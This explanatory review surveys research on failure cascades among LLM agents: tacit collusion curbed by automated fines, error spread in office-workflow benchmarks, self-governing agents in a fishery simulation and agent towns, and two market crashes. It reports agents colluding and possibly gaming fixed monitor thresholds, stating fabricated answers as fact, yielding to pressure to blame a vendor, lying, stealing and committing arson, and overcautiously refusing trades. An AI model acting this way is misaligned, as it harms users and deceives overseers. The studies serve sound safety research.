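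Live language models can also react too strongly. When GPT-4o Mini traded in a SWARM market with deceptive agents, it turned down about 73 of 80 possible trades. Its caution nearly stopped the market, even without a breaker. In another test, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made eight times as many proposals as scripted ones. Settings tuned on scripted agents could therefore be far too loose or too strict for live ones, though Aiersilan and Savitt warn that their tests with live models were small.

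### Fines for language models that collude

In the *Institutional AI* experiment (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), live models do respond to penalties. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of two products to make. The more they produce, the lower the price. The firms can't talk to each other, but they can still collude by each specialising in a different product.

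The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same model for every firm in some runs and different models in others. The first arrangement had no rules. In the second, each firm's instructions included a written ban on collusion. The third added enforcement by a program that checked public market data for signs of collusion, such as each firm concentrating on one product.

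The program first issues a warning. If the signs persist, it fines the firm 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it can suspend a firm from the market for several rounds. A firm can gradually regain good standing by competing again.

To deter a firm that cares only about profit, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $300 per round and the program catches it half the time, the penalty must cost the firm at least $600.

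Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each product.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more under it, with an average collusion grade of 3.60 compared with 2.93 without the ban. Enforcement lowered the average grade for all three models and all three pairs of different models.

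The threat of punishment alone was not enough, and the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It imposed 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. It rejected another 244 suspensions because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. SWARM's breaker, by contrast, has no lesser penalty to impose first.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Under enforcement, the firms also received a new notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. A fourth arrangement with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement comes from the notices.

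The program also looks for specialisation and market dominance, the same signs that determine the grade. A firm could learn to avoid those signs and still keep prices high another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds, and their rules are public, whereas Tomašev and colleagues recommend secrecy. However, profits were 16% lower than with no rules, which suggests that the firms competed more, although the fines account for some of the fall.

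## Retries and reviewers in simulated office workflows

Fines can change the behaviour of agents that break rules for profit. Failures in office workflows are more often honest mistakes, and operators usually respond by repeating the failed step or adding a reviewer. Two benchmarks from 2026 give very different results for how far such mistakes spread. In *OrchestraBench*, published in August, most hidden errors reached every later step. In *EAIR*, published in October, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) found that most contracts in a simulated office bypassed the reviewer who could consult company policy, but the whole failure reached approval in only 6 of 240 runs.

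### Five faults in a chain of calculations

The main *OrchestraBench* test is a chain of arithmetic steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, performs all the steps, and a program compares each result with the right answer. The researchers plant one fault per run by changing a prompt. They use five types of fault:

- Tool error: a tool that the agent needs fails.
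- Ambiguous delegation: the instruction leaves the intended operation unclear.
- Polluted context: the agent's working material contains false information.
- Conflicting outputs: earlier results disagree.
- Premature action: the agent acts before it has what it needs.

Cascade radius is the number of later steps that a fault corrupts, and in the main test it could be at most two. The researchers ran each fault 30 times, for 150 runs in all, under three policies. The first always handles a step the same way, the second chooses a method based on keywords and flags, and the third adds automatic retries to the second.

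They then repeated the experiment, presenting the same calculations as a loan approval handled by an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

| Fault | Arithmetic: correct at the end | Arithmetic: average radius | Loan approval: correct at the end | Loan approval: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 100% | 0 | 70% | 0.60 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 1.40 | 40% | 1.20 |
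| Polluted context | 0% | 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 |
| Premature action | 0% | 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 |

The faults ranked in the same order when the setting changed, but the score on tool errors was no longer perfect. With 30 runs each, the rise in ambiguous delegation from 30% to 40% could easily be chance.

In every row, the radius is exactly twice the failure rate. For example, 70% of the ambiguous arithmetic runs failed, and their radius is 1.40. This fits a pattern in which the agent either handled the fault where it occurred or got both later steps wrong. Later steps apparently never corrected an error that reached them.

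The damage grew with the length of the chain. Averaged over the four faults other than tool errors, the radius rose from 0.9 in chains of three steps to 4.7 in chains of seven. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly by design, since a correct calculation on a wrong input gives a wrong result.

### Why a retry repeats a hidden error

Suppose a step should double 12, but polluted context gives the agent 15. The agent doubles it correctly and returns 30 instead of 24, with no error message. If the system repeats the step, the agent reads the same 15 and returns 30 again. In *OrchestraBench*, retries never rescued a run with polluted context, conflicting outputs or premature action, and only delayed detection.

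Retries work when each attempt has a fresh chance of success. If attempts fail independently half the time, three in a row all fail only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). But if the cause of the failure stays in place, every retry fails too. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives an example from a controlled test of recovery budgets, in which the success rate stayed at 25% with retries alone but reached 55% with either replanning the task or matching the repair to the fault.

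In the arithmetic test, the agent succeeded in all 30 runs with tool errors, including those under policies without retries, because it did the sums by hand. Retries therefore don't explain its success there either. An agent can't use a similar workaround when a customer record is missing, because it can't calculate what the record contains.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) is a harder test of tool faults that gave single agents real files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs set up with a fault, four models answered correctly 46% of the time overall, ranging from 19% for the weakest to 68% for the best. In 17% of runs, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

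Three of the nine faults were temporary: timeouts, network errors and locked databases. Each retry had a 50% chance of working. Agents recovered in only 55% to 60% of runs with these faults, about the same as for a missing file (59%) or malformed data (56%), where repeating the call never helps. Some failures may have happened because the tasks were hard rather than because agents recovered poorly, but agents made little use of the retries that could have worked.

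Truncated data did the most damage. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs with truncated data, compared with 15% when the system denied them access. Truncation is harder to notice than a denial because a truncated table looks like a successful result. Agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs with truncated or malformed data.

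Messages between agents have the same weakness. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), messages that arrived incomplete accounted for 70% of undetected failures.

### Five office scenarios

Ma and colleagues study failures that arise between agents with different roles, permissions and information. The group can break a company rule even when each agent acts reasonably on what it can see.

| Scenario | Failure | Runs with the failure |
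|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | Payments by several agents together exceed a $40 cap | 47 of 60 |
| Outage report | A reviewer blames an outside vendor because a powerful vice-president does | 24 of 120 |
| Discount request | An email misstates whether the company has approved a discount or received a request for one | 38 of 150 |
| Restricted records | An employee receives information that they have no right to see | 70 of 90 |
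| Contract review | The contract bypasses the only reviewer with access to company policy | 149 of 240 |

The researchers ran each of the five scenarios with ten models. In four scenarios, all ten models produced the failure at least once, and in the outage scenario, six did.

### From the wrong reviewer to approval

In the contract scenario, an orchestrator must get a $180,000-a-year software agreement reviewed within 12 hours. A legal agent, a commercial agent and a general analyst each describe their abilities and estimate how long they would take. Only the legal agent can open the company's policies, but its instructions push it to quote several days. The orchestrator picks one reviewer and condenses the report into a summary, which is all the approver sees. The summary has no field for the reviewer's identity.

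The contract has three defects. The decisive one is a clause that lets the supplier process data in any country, although company policy requires data to stay in the European Economic Area unless several safeguards are in place. The clause reads like ordinary legal wording.

The orchestrator bypassed the legal agent in 62% of runs, mostly choosing the general analyst instead. Ma and colleagues scored how well each review caught the decisive clause, and gave half credit to reviews that raised a concern without identifying the policy conflict. The legal agent's reviews averaged 84%, and the analyst's averaged 35%.

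They then sorted all 240 runs by how far the failure got.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The review fully identified the decisive clause | 75 |
| The review fell short, but the summary still warned of a risk | 126 |
| The summary lost the warning, but the failure stopped at approval | 33 |
| The failure went all the way through approval | 6 |

The 149 bypassed reviews were counted separately from the stages in this table, so 149 is not the denominator for the six runs. A general analyst sometimes raises a useful warning, and a legal reviewer sometimes misses the clause.

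The final figure is low because it counts only runs in which three checks failed in a row. Reviews fell short in 165 of 240 runs (69%), the warning then disappeared in 39 of those 165 (24%), and approval failed in 6 of those 39 (15%). All three failures therefore occurred in 6 of the 240 runs (2.5%).

More than six bad contracts may have been approved. A run leaves the sequence once a warning survives in the summary, even if the approver ignores it, and Ma and colleagues do not report harmful approvals separately. Every run also used the same defective contract, so an approver that rejected everything would have looked perfect. The 33 late stops may therefore reflect general caution, and the study can't show how many sound contracts such an approver would hold up.

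Better routing prevented more failures from starting. With the standard deadline, the orchestrator bypassed the legal agent in 23 of 30 runs. A relaxed deadline cut that to 6, and a written list of the reviewers' verified abilities cut it to 16.

### Why so few failures reached the end

In the five-agent teams that Xie and colleagues used to fit their model of spread, a planted codeword reached 82% to 100% of agents. That experiment counted an agent as soon as it repeated the codeword, whereas a contract run had to fail at review, in the summary and at approval before it counted as a complete failure. The two results therefore don't conflict. The arithmetic chain differs from the contract review in similar ways:

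| | Arithmetic chain | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | Bad or unclear input to a calculation | A task given to a poorly equipped reviewer |
| Evidence at later steps | Usually only the earlier result | The contract for the reviewer, a summary for the approver |
| What counts as arrival | A wrong number at a later step | An incomplete review, a lost warning and a failed approval in one run |

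Near-total spread can also happen in an office workflow. In the restricted-records scenario, an assistant with access only to a public directory asked a specialist for help, and the specialist revealed restricted information in 73 of 90 runs. The assistant passed it to the employee in 70 of those 73.

The discount scenario falls in between. An internal record or draft misstated the situation in 96 of 150 runs, and the agents stopped 60 of these errors before they reached the customer. Some of the 60 never reached the customer because no email was sent, which happened in 50 of the 150 runs. Holding an email can be the right decision when nobody has approved the discount, but it means that not all of the 60 stopped errors led to correct emails.

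### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer that reads only the faulty output is in much the same position as an agent that retries. *OrchestraBench* tested this by asking a model to detect and correct planted faults. The model recovered 67% of runs with faults other than tool errors when it was given the correct value from the previous step, but 8% without that value, which was no better than the ordinary policies. The 67% is optimistic because few real systems can supply a value that is known to be correct.

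A reviewer can check work against the original task. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) planted a wrong value at the start of a four-step pipeline that solved maths problems, then compared an inspector that could read the original problem with one that could not. Access to the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points across four small open-weight models.

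The inspector that was not given the problem statement changed no results on two of the models. On the other two, it made a pipeline with no planted fault worse, by 19 and 13 points. Passing along all the earlier steps' outputs did not make up for the missing problem statement, because those outputs contained the fault. A pipeline may also be the wrong design for such tasks, since a single direct request to the model beat the original pipeline on three of the four models when no fault was planted.

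Access to evidence helps only if reviewers use it. In the outage scenario, reviewers could open logs showing that an internal change had caused the failure. Those who opened at least one relevant record publicly blamed the vendor in 2 of 438 runs, compared with 37 of 42 for those who opened none. Because reviewers chose whether to look, part of this gap may be due to more careful models being more likely to open the records. But pressure also made reviewers less likely to look. They opened a relevant record in 117 of 120 runs when an intern blamed the vendor, and in 94 of 120 when a vice-president with power over their staffing and performance ratings did.

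*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents often neglected evidence of errors. In 72% of the recorded failed runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. For code, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate reviewer that starts from the acceptance criteria and runs its own checks instead of rereading the code author's reasoning.

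An automatic check can force a comparison between an answer and the tool outputs, but it can miss errors caused by incomplete data if it uses the same data. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checks whether the figures in an answer appear in the tool outputs and recalculates some totals. It raised correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut confident wrong ones from 17% to 11%. With truncated data, confident wrong answers fell from 38% to 32%. The monitor can't detect that a total is wrong by recalculating it from the same partial table.

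Ma and colleagues also built independent evidence into their workflows. In the outage scenario, a separate checker now compares the proposed cause with trusted records before an agent can enter it in the official report. In 20 new runs, every report was complete and none wrongly blamed the vendor. In the contract scenario, nobody can sign without evidence of a legal review of that particular contract. The contract was escalated in all 20 new runs, which was correct because every contract was defective. The researchers still need to test whether a sound contract can be signed under this rule.

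The new runs all used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that the original outage and contract experiments did not include, so the change of model may explain part of the improvement.

### Whether better models would help

*OrchestraBench* repeated the arithmetic test with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both recovered from every tool error but never from polluted context or premature action. Opus recovered in 10% of runs with conflicting outputs, but it handled ambiguous instructions correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 33% for Sonnet 4.6.

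Models varied much more in the contract scenario, where GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the legal reviewer in 17% of runs and Mistral Large 3 did so in 92%. The other eight models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta. No model was safest in all five scenarios.

Newer models already exist, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Kaynar and colleagues used to grade answers. A newer model might choose reviewers better or detect that a table looks incomplete, but it couldn't recover a missing figure unless the workflow provided another source or a way to derive it.

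## Agent societies that make their own rules

In the bank and the office workflows, a failure spreads when one agent uses another's output. Agents that share a resource can harm each other without exchanging anything, because when one takes too much, less is left for the others. There is then no message to screen. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated fishery where live language models write and vote on their own laws.

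### How one agent's catch can starve the others

The fishery extends GovSim, an existing test of whether language models can share a renewable resource. Five agents fish from one lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity:

next stock = the smaller of next round's capacity and 2 × (stock − total catch)

Each agent needs 7 fish per round. An agent that catches fewer has to make up the difference from its savings. If it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good. If the lake collapses, the run ends early.

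Five agents each need 7 fish per round, or 35 in total. If the lake holds 70 fish and they take 35, the remaining 35 double and restore the stock to 70. Below 70, the stock shrinks even if every agent takes only its minimum. Suppose the lake starts with 100 fish, four agents take 7 each and the fifth takes 42. The remaining 30 fish double to 60. If all five agents then take only 7 each per round, the stock falls to 50 and then to 30. The fourth round starts with 5 fewer fish than the agents need.

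Rehm tested three versions of the lake. The abundant lake keeps a capacity of 100 and can support a catch of 50 per round. The tight lake shrinks to a capacity of 65, so five agents can survive only by using the early surplus carefully. The scarce lake shrinks to 56 and then supports a catch of only 28, too little for five agents.

### Proposing, testing and voting on laws

After fishing, the agents discuss the situation, and each may propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, penalise agents that exceed the limit, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game.

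The system first runs each law on a copy of the world. If the law breaks a constraint, for example by creating resources from nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. The voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

The system rejects any catch limit that would force an agent to starve. Catch limits therefore can't solve the problem in the scarce lake, where the agents must share out savings or remove an agent.

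Rehm measures survival in two ways. A run achieves "intact-community survival" if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. The weaker measure requires only that the run lasts all 12 rounds with at least one agent remaining. Exile doesn't count as starvation, so a group can be "intact" even if it has exiled most of its members.

### Votes, a single ruler and a reserve

Rehm ran each arrangement 40 times, five times with each of eight models. Agents without laws could still talk to each other. Under a single ruler, one agent could enact laws without a vote. In the reserve arrangement, the treasury started with 100 units, but the agents had to pass a law to distribute them. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported averages.

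| Lake | Arrangement | Full runs without starvation (of 40) | Full runs with anyone left (of 40) | Agents left at the end (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | No laws | 21 | 29 | 125 |
| Abundant | Majority vote | 30 | 34 | 159 |
| Tight | No laws | 2 | 8 | 21 |
| Tight | Majority vote | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| Scarce | No laws | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Scarce | Majority vote | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Scarce | Single ruler | 6 | 11 | 19 |
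| Scarce | Majority vote with a reserve | 11 | 13 | 56 |
| Scarce | Majority vote with extended reasoning | 11 | 15 | 33 |

In the abundant lake, groups survived without starvation in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. Rehm paired runs with and without laws that used the same model and random seed. The group with laws did better in 12 pairs, worse in 3, and the same in 25. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%, so the improvement could be chance. Four of the nine additional successes came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

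In the scarce lake, majority voting made almost no difference. The reserve and extended reasoning each raised the number of successes from 1 to 11 (p = 0.002 and p = 0.006, respectively). Both p-values would stay below 0.02 after a standard correction for the three comparisons with ordinary majority voting, so these are the best-supported differences in the main experiment. The single ruler's increase from 1 to 6 is less certain (p = 0.062), and four of the six successes came from Qwen 3.5 122B.

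These tests treat the 40 pairs as independent, although each model appears in five of them. All 11 successes with a reserve came from three models, so it is hard to predict whether a ninth model would benefit.

The reserve changes the supply of fish as well as the rules. If half the lake's capacity is a safe catch, the scarce lake provides about 380 fish over 12 rounds, but five agents need 420. A reserve of 100 covers the gap. Ten of the 11 successful groups with a reserve kept all five members, while all 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed some members.

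The single ruler's result is also hard to interpret because rulers enacted only 3.27 laws per run, compared with 3.73 under majority vote and 10.62 with extended reasoning. Rehm notes that the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of passing fewer laws.

### What removing an agent does for the others

Halting one agent in the simulated bank leaves others idle, whereas removing one from the lake leaves more fish for the rest. The remaining four agents need 28 fish per round, so the stock has to stay above 56 instead of 70.

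In the earlier example, removing one agent when the lake has 60 fish is enough to reverse the decline. The stock rises to 64 in the next round and 72 in the one after. If the group waits until the stock is 50, it has to remove two agents, and at 30 it has to remove three.

Rehm's results on timing are consistent with this arithmetic. All seven runs with a first removal in rounds 0 to 2 avoided starvation, compared with one of the six with a first removal in round 6 or later. But the samples are tiny, and groups that act early may have been less likely to starve anyway.

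In the only successful majority-vote run in the scarce lake, the agents passed a law that exiled four of the five, including the agent that wrote it. The vote was three to two, and all three votes in favor came from agents the law exiled. The four exiled agents stopped working, as they would under a permanent freeze in the simulated market. The run counts as intact, but an operator who needs all five agents would consider it a failure.

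### Why removal laws fail

In the scarce lake, agents under majority vote proposed 118 laws whose previews named the agents to be removed, and passed two of them. Of the 118 laws, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once. Agents facing removal voted yes 6% of the time, and even those that would have stayed voted yes only 18% of the time.

The way a ballot presents a removal has a large effect on how models vote. Rehm took a law from one run, varied when the removal it called for would happen, and put each version to the eight models in separate votes outside the game. When the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only if the stock later fell to 10 or below, the ballot listed no immediate effects and 55% of votes were in favour.

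A follow-up with 1,913 votes varied the name and the timing separately.

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 15% | 9% |
| Deferred removal | 55% | 33% |

Most voters knew what the deferred law did. In the original test, two thirds mentioned the removal in their reasons when they saw the usual summary, and 80% did when they saw the full program.

An added note could also change how agents voted on their own removal. In scarce conditions, agents accepted removal in 34% of votes without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community and 2.5% with a note about self-interest. The duty note also praised removal laws and promised that sacrifice would bring reward through the group's survival, so its effect can't be attributed to a sense of duty alone.

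Deferring removals makes removal laws easier to pass, but it may not save the lake. Across all the experiments, agents passed 66 deferred removal laws, and only 24 of them were in runs that later removed anyone. A removal triggered at 10 fish would also come far too late for five agents that need 35.

### Five towns with the same institutions

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) kept the institutions fixed and varied the models. It used five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

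Each agent's energy falls constantly, and recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and can earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also steal credits, although theft, violence and arson are illegal. An agent dies if the others vote to remove it. It also dies if its energy stays depleted for more than 48 hours, according to *What No Benchmark Can Measure*. New laws need the support of 70% of the agents.

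| Town | Agents alive at the end | New articles in the constitution | Possible violations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | 600 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 23 |

The counts in the last column come from a language model that checked every logged action. They include failed attempts, mentions of crimes and false alarms, so they overstate the number of crimes. The Claude town had no completed thefts, assaults or arson, although some of its agents lied about having no credits.

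### How the populations collapsed

In the Grok town, the agent Blackbox punched the agent Anchor at 18:25 on the first day, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had broken the law by the end of the day, and the retaliation continued. Akkil and colleagues write that all ten agents were gone within four days, although their daily log lists new violations on a sixth calendar date.

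Theft could have killed agents by leaving them unable to pay for energy, but the paper doesn't trace the individual deaths. Violence alone doesn't explain the collapse. All ten Gemini agents survived, even though they committed violations in 5.3% of their actions, compared with 4.6% for Grok agents. One Grok agent, Mira, told others that it was dying and needed one credit while it held about 15. It could afford to recharge but never did.

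The agents in the GPT-5-mini town committed almost no crimes and cast no votes. They made only two proposals, according to Gizmodo. Emergence AI, which built the platform, reports in its post *EMERGENCE WORLD* that the agents neglected the actions they needed to survive and that all ten died within seven days.

In the mixed town, seven agents died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown. The agents' names are the same in every town, but the models behind them differ. Arson directly affected other agents because a fire closes a building for four hours, and agents need to be at home to recharge.

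Kade, a Claude agent whose home Flora had burned, threatened Flora and stole from it twice on day 10. In the all-Claude town, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. This is the study's clearest case of one agent's behaviour provoking another's, though it involved only three of Kade's 4,122 actions in the mixed town.

Crime in the mixed town later levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI reports that the plateau came when seven agents died. The company also counts 352 crimes in this town instead of 237, so the exact totals are unreliable.

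### Which study can credit the rules

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", without giving the exact number, and report one representative run for each. They say the broad outcome was the same each time. This makes it less likely that the differences between towns are due to chance, but readers can't calculate how often a given town collapses.

All five towns also had the same voting rule and starting constitution, and all could make laws, so the study can't show whether governance kept the Claude agents alive. They passed far more constitutional articles than the Gemini agents, yet both populations survived. Agents whose model is good at planning might both pass more laws and remember to recharge, even if the laws have no effect.

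Rehm's experiment compares the same model with and without the rules, so a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the rules. Outcomes also varied greatly between models under the same rule. With majority voting in the abundant lake, five models avoided starvation in all five runs, while Mistral Large 3 avoided it in none.

### Cascade or common cause

If ten agents run on the same model and all forget to recharge, they can all die within a week without harming each other. Their failures have a common cause and are not a cascade. This difference affects which rule would help, because removing one bad agent can stop a cascade but does little if the other nine have the same flaw.

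One way to tell the two apart is to run the same group with and without a seed failure. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this in GovSim with groups of four. In some runs, one agent followed an uncooperative strategy, such as taking more than its share or making false promises.

| Model | Average rounds survived, all cooperative | Average rounds survived, one uncooperative |
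|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini groups lasted all 12 rounds without a bad agent but collapsed with one, which is a cascade through a shared resource. The share of catches above the sustainable level rose from zero to 34%. If each agent fishes once per round, one agent makes only a quarter of the catches, so some cooperative agents must have overfished too. Mistral-7B groups collapsed after one round with or without the bad agent, so their failure had a common cause.

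Rehm planted no bad agents, but the results for individual models hint at why groups failed. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 groups overfished the abundant lake in every round, and all five agents were still in the game when each run ended. The whole group seems to have made the same mistake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) similarly attributes most failures in earlier GovSim results to models' inability to reason about the long-term effects of their catches. A law that limits everyone's catch suits this kind of failure, and with law-making, Haiku groups avoided starvation in four of five runs.

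Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way. Without laws, its groups never overfished the abundant lake, yet agents starved in all five runs, and only 1.6 of the five agents survived on average. The lake could have fed them all, so the ones that starved must have caught too little.

In the scarce lake, the environment itself is a common cause of failure. If all five agents take 7 fish each from the start, the stock goes from 100 to 85, 70, 56, 42 and 14, so there are too few fish for them in the sixth round although no agent has been greedy. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, distinguishes this case from poor coordination by calculating whether a central planner could have sustained the resource.

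An agent's death from starvation can also protect the others, because it leaves them 7 more fish per round. Without laws, eight of the 40 groups in the scarce lake lasted all 12 rounds, and each had lost at least one agent to starvation.

The evidence from Emergence World is less clear. The GPT-5-mini deaths look like a shared failure rather than a cascade, since the agents all neglected their own survival and hardly interacted through laws or crime. The Grok town had a chain of retaliation, but nobody has shown that it caused the deaths. Grok agents committed violations in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town and 4.6% in the all-Grok town, so their behaviour may depend on their neighbours. Rerunning the all-Grok town without Blackbox's first punch, or with a peaceful agent in place of Blackbox, would test whether that punch set off the violence.

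## Cascades in real systems that had safeguards

Researchers could rerun the Grok town without its first event, but nobody can do that with a real stock market crash or security breach. Real events do, however, include things the simulations leave out, such as outside buyers who can step in, or agents that build channels their operator never gave them.

### 6 May 2010: one pause of five seconds

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then rebounded within minutes. The staffs of two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of their account concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.

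An investment firm was using an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price or time, so it sold faster as trading grew heavier. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the firm more than five hours.

Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' figures. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion. Over the same period, all "fundamental" sellers (those who wanted to reduce their holdings rather than trade in and out within minutes) sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000.

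Other traders were also withdrawing, and standing orders to buy the E-Mini fell from about $6 billion to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the falling futures and sold SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, spreading the fall to the stock market. The E-Mini lost 5% and SPY 6% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, orders to buy SPY had shrunk to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of their morning level.

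At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange designed it for falls driven by stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. FIA, a futures industry association, explains that traders can send in new orders during the pause, and the exchange matches them against the waiting stop-loss orders. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised. In slides from a public meeting that May, SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause.

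The timing is one reason to think the pause stopped the cascade. Another is that the selling program still had about 40,000 contracts left at 2:45 and kept selling them while prices recovered. The pause may have worked by giving buyers time to return, since it didn't remove the seller.

The recovery was incomplete, though. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA reports that the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. FIA also puts the worst of the turmoil between 2:30 and 3:00, so some of it came after the pause.

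There is also no way to observe what would have happened on 6 May without the pause. A 5% fall in a few minutes might have attracted buyers anyway. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets, but it was recommending its own safeguard.

The cause of the fall is just as uncertain. The program looks decisive if we assume that everyone else would have traded the same way in a calmer market. Without its 35,000 contracts, fundamental sellers would then have sold about 45,000, fewer than the 50,000 that fundamental buyers bought. But some of the other traders probably sold because prices were falling, and others bought because prices had fallen.

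SWARM's circuit breaker is the simulated rule closest to the CME's pause, but it freezes individual agents, while the CME stopped all trading in one market for a fixed and very short time. No simulation described here includes a market-wide pause that ends automatically, or lets outsiders bring in new money while trading is stopped.

### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand separate halts

After the 2010 crash, US markets adopted a rule that pauses trading in single securities, which Gerig and Murphy (2016) describe in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. The rule sets a band around each security's reference price, which is based on its average price over the last five minutes. For the most heavily traded securities, the band is 5% either way, or 10% in the first 15 minutes of the day. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds,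 trading in that security stops for at least five minutes.

On 24 August 2015, the market was falling before it opened. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that by 9:30 a.m. SPY was more than 5% below its previous close and the E-Mini had fallen to its 5% limit, the lowest price the exchange allowed. Safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange then delayed the opening of many stocks. Nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds (ETFs) did not start trading at the open, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

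An ETF is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange. Traders normally keep its price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, which requires current prices for both. Suppose a fund holds ten stocks that were each worth $10 at the last close. Five have opened at $9.50. The other five haven't opened, and a trader thinks each could be worth anything from $8 to $10, so the fund could be worth anything from $87.50 to $97.50. A cautious trader will bid near the bottom of that range or not bid, so the fund's price can fall further than the value of its stocks.

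Most of the day's halts were in the funds themselves. InvestmentNews reports the SEC's count of 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that includes ETFs, and 220 were in other securities. Those 327 products halted just over three times each on average, while about 80% of exchange-traded products never halted. Because so few halts were in ordinary shares, safeguards on stocks made funds harder to price mainly through late openings.

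After trading in a fund halted, another safeguard slowed its recovery. To prevent extreme prices, NYSE Arca, an exchange where many ETFs trade, limited how far a price could move when trading reopened. Financial Advisor reports that the SEC's analysis found these limits restricted how quickly funds could rebound and may have caused further delays.

Together these findings suggest that local halts can spread disruption. When some stocks open late, traders can't value the funds that hold them. The funds then fall far enough to trigger their own halts, and the reopening limits keep the funds' prices low.

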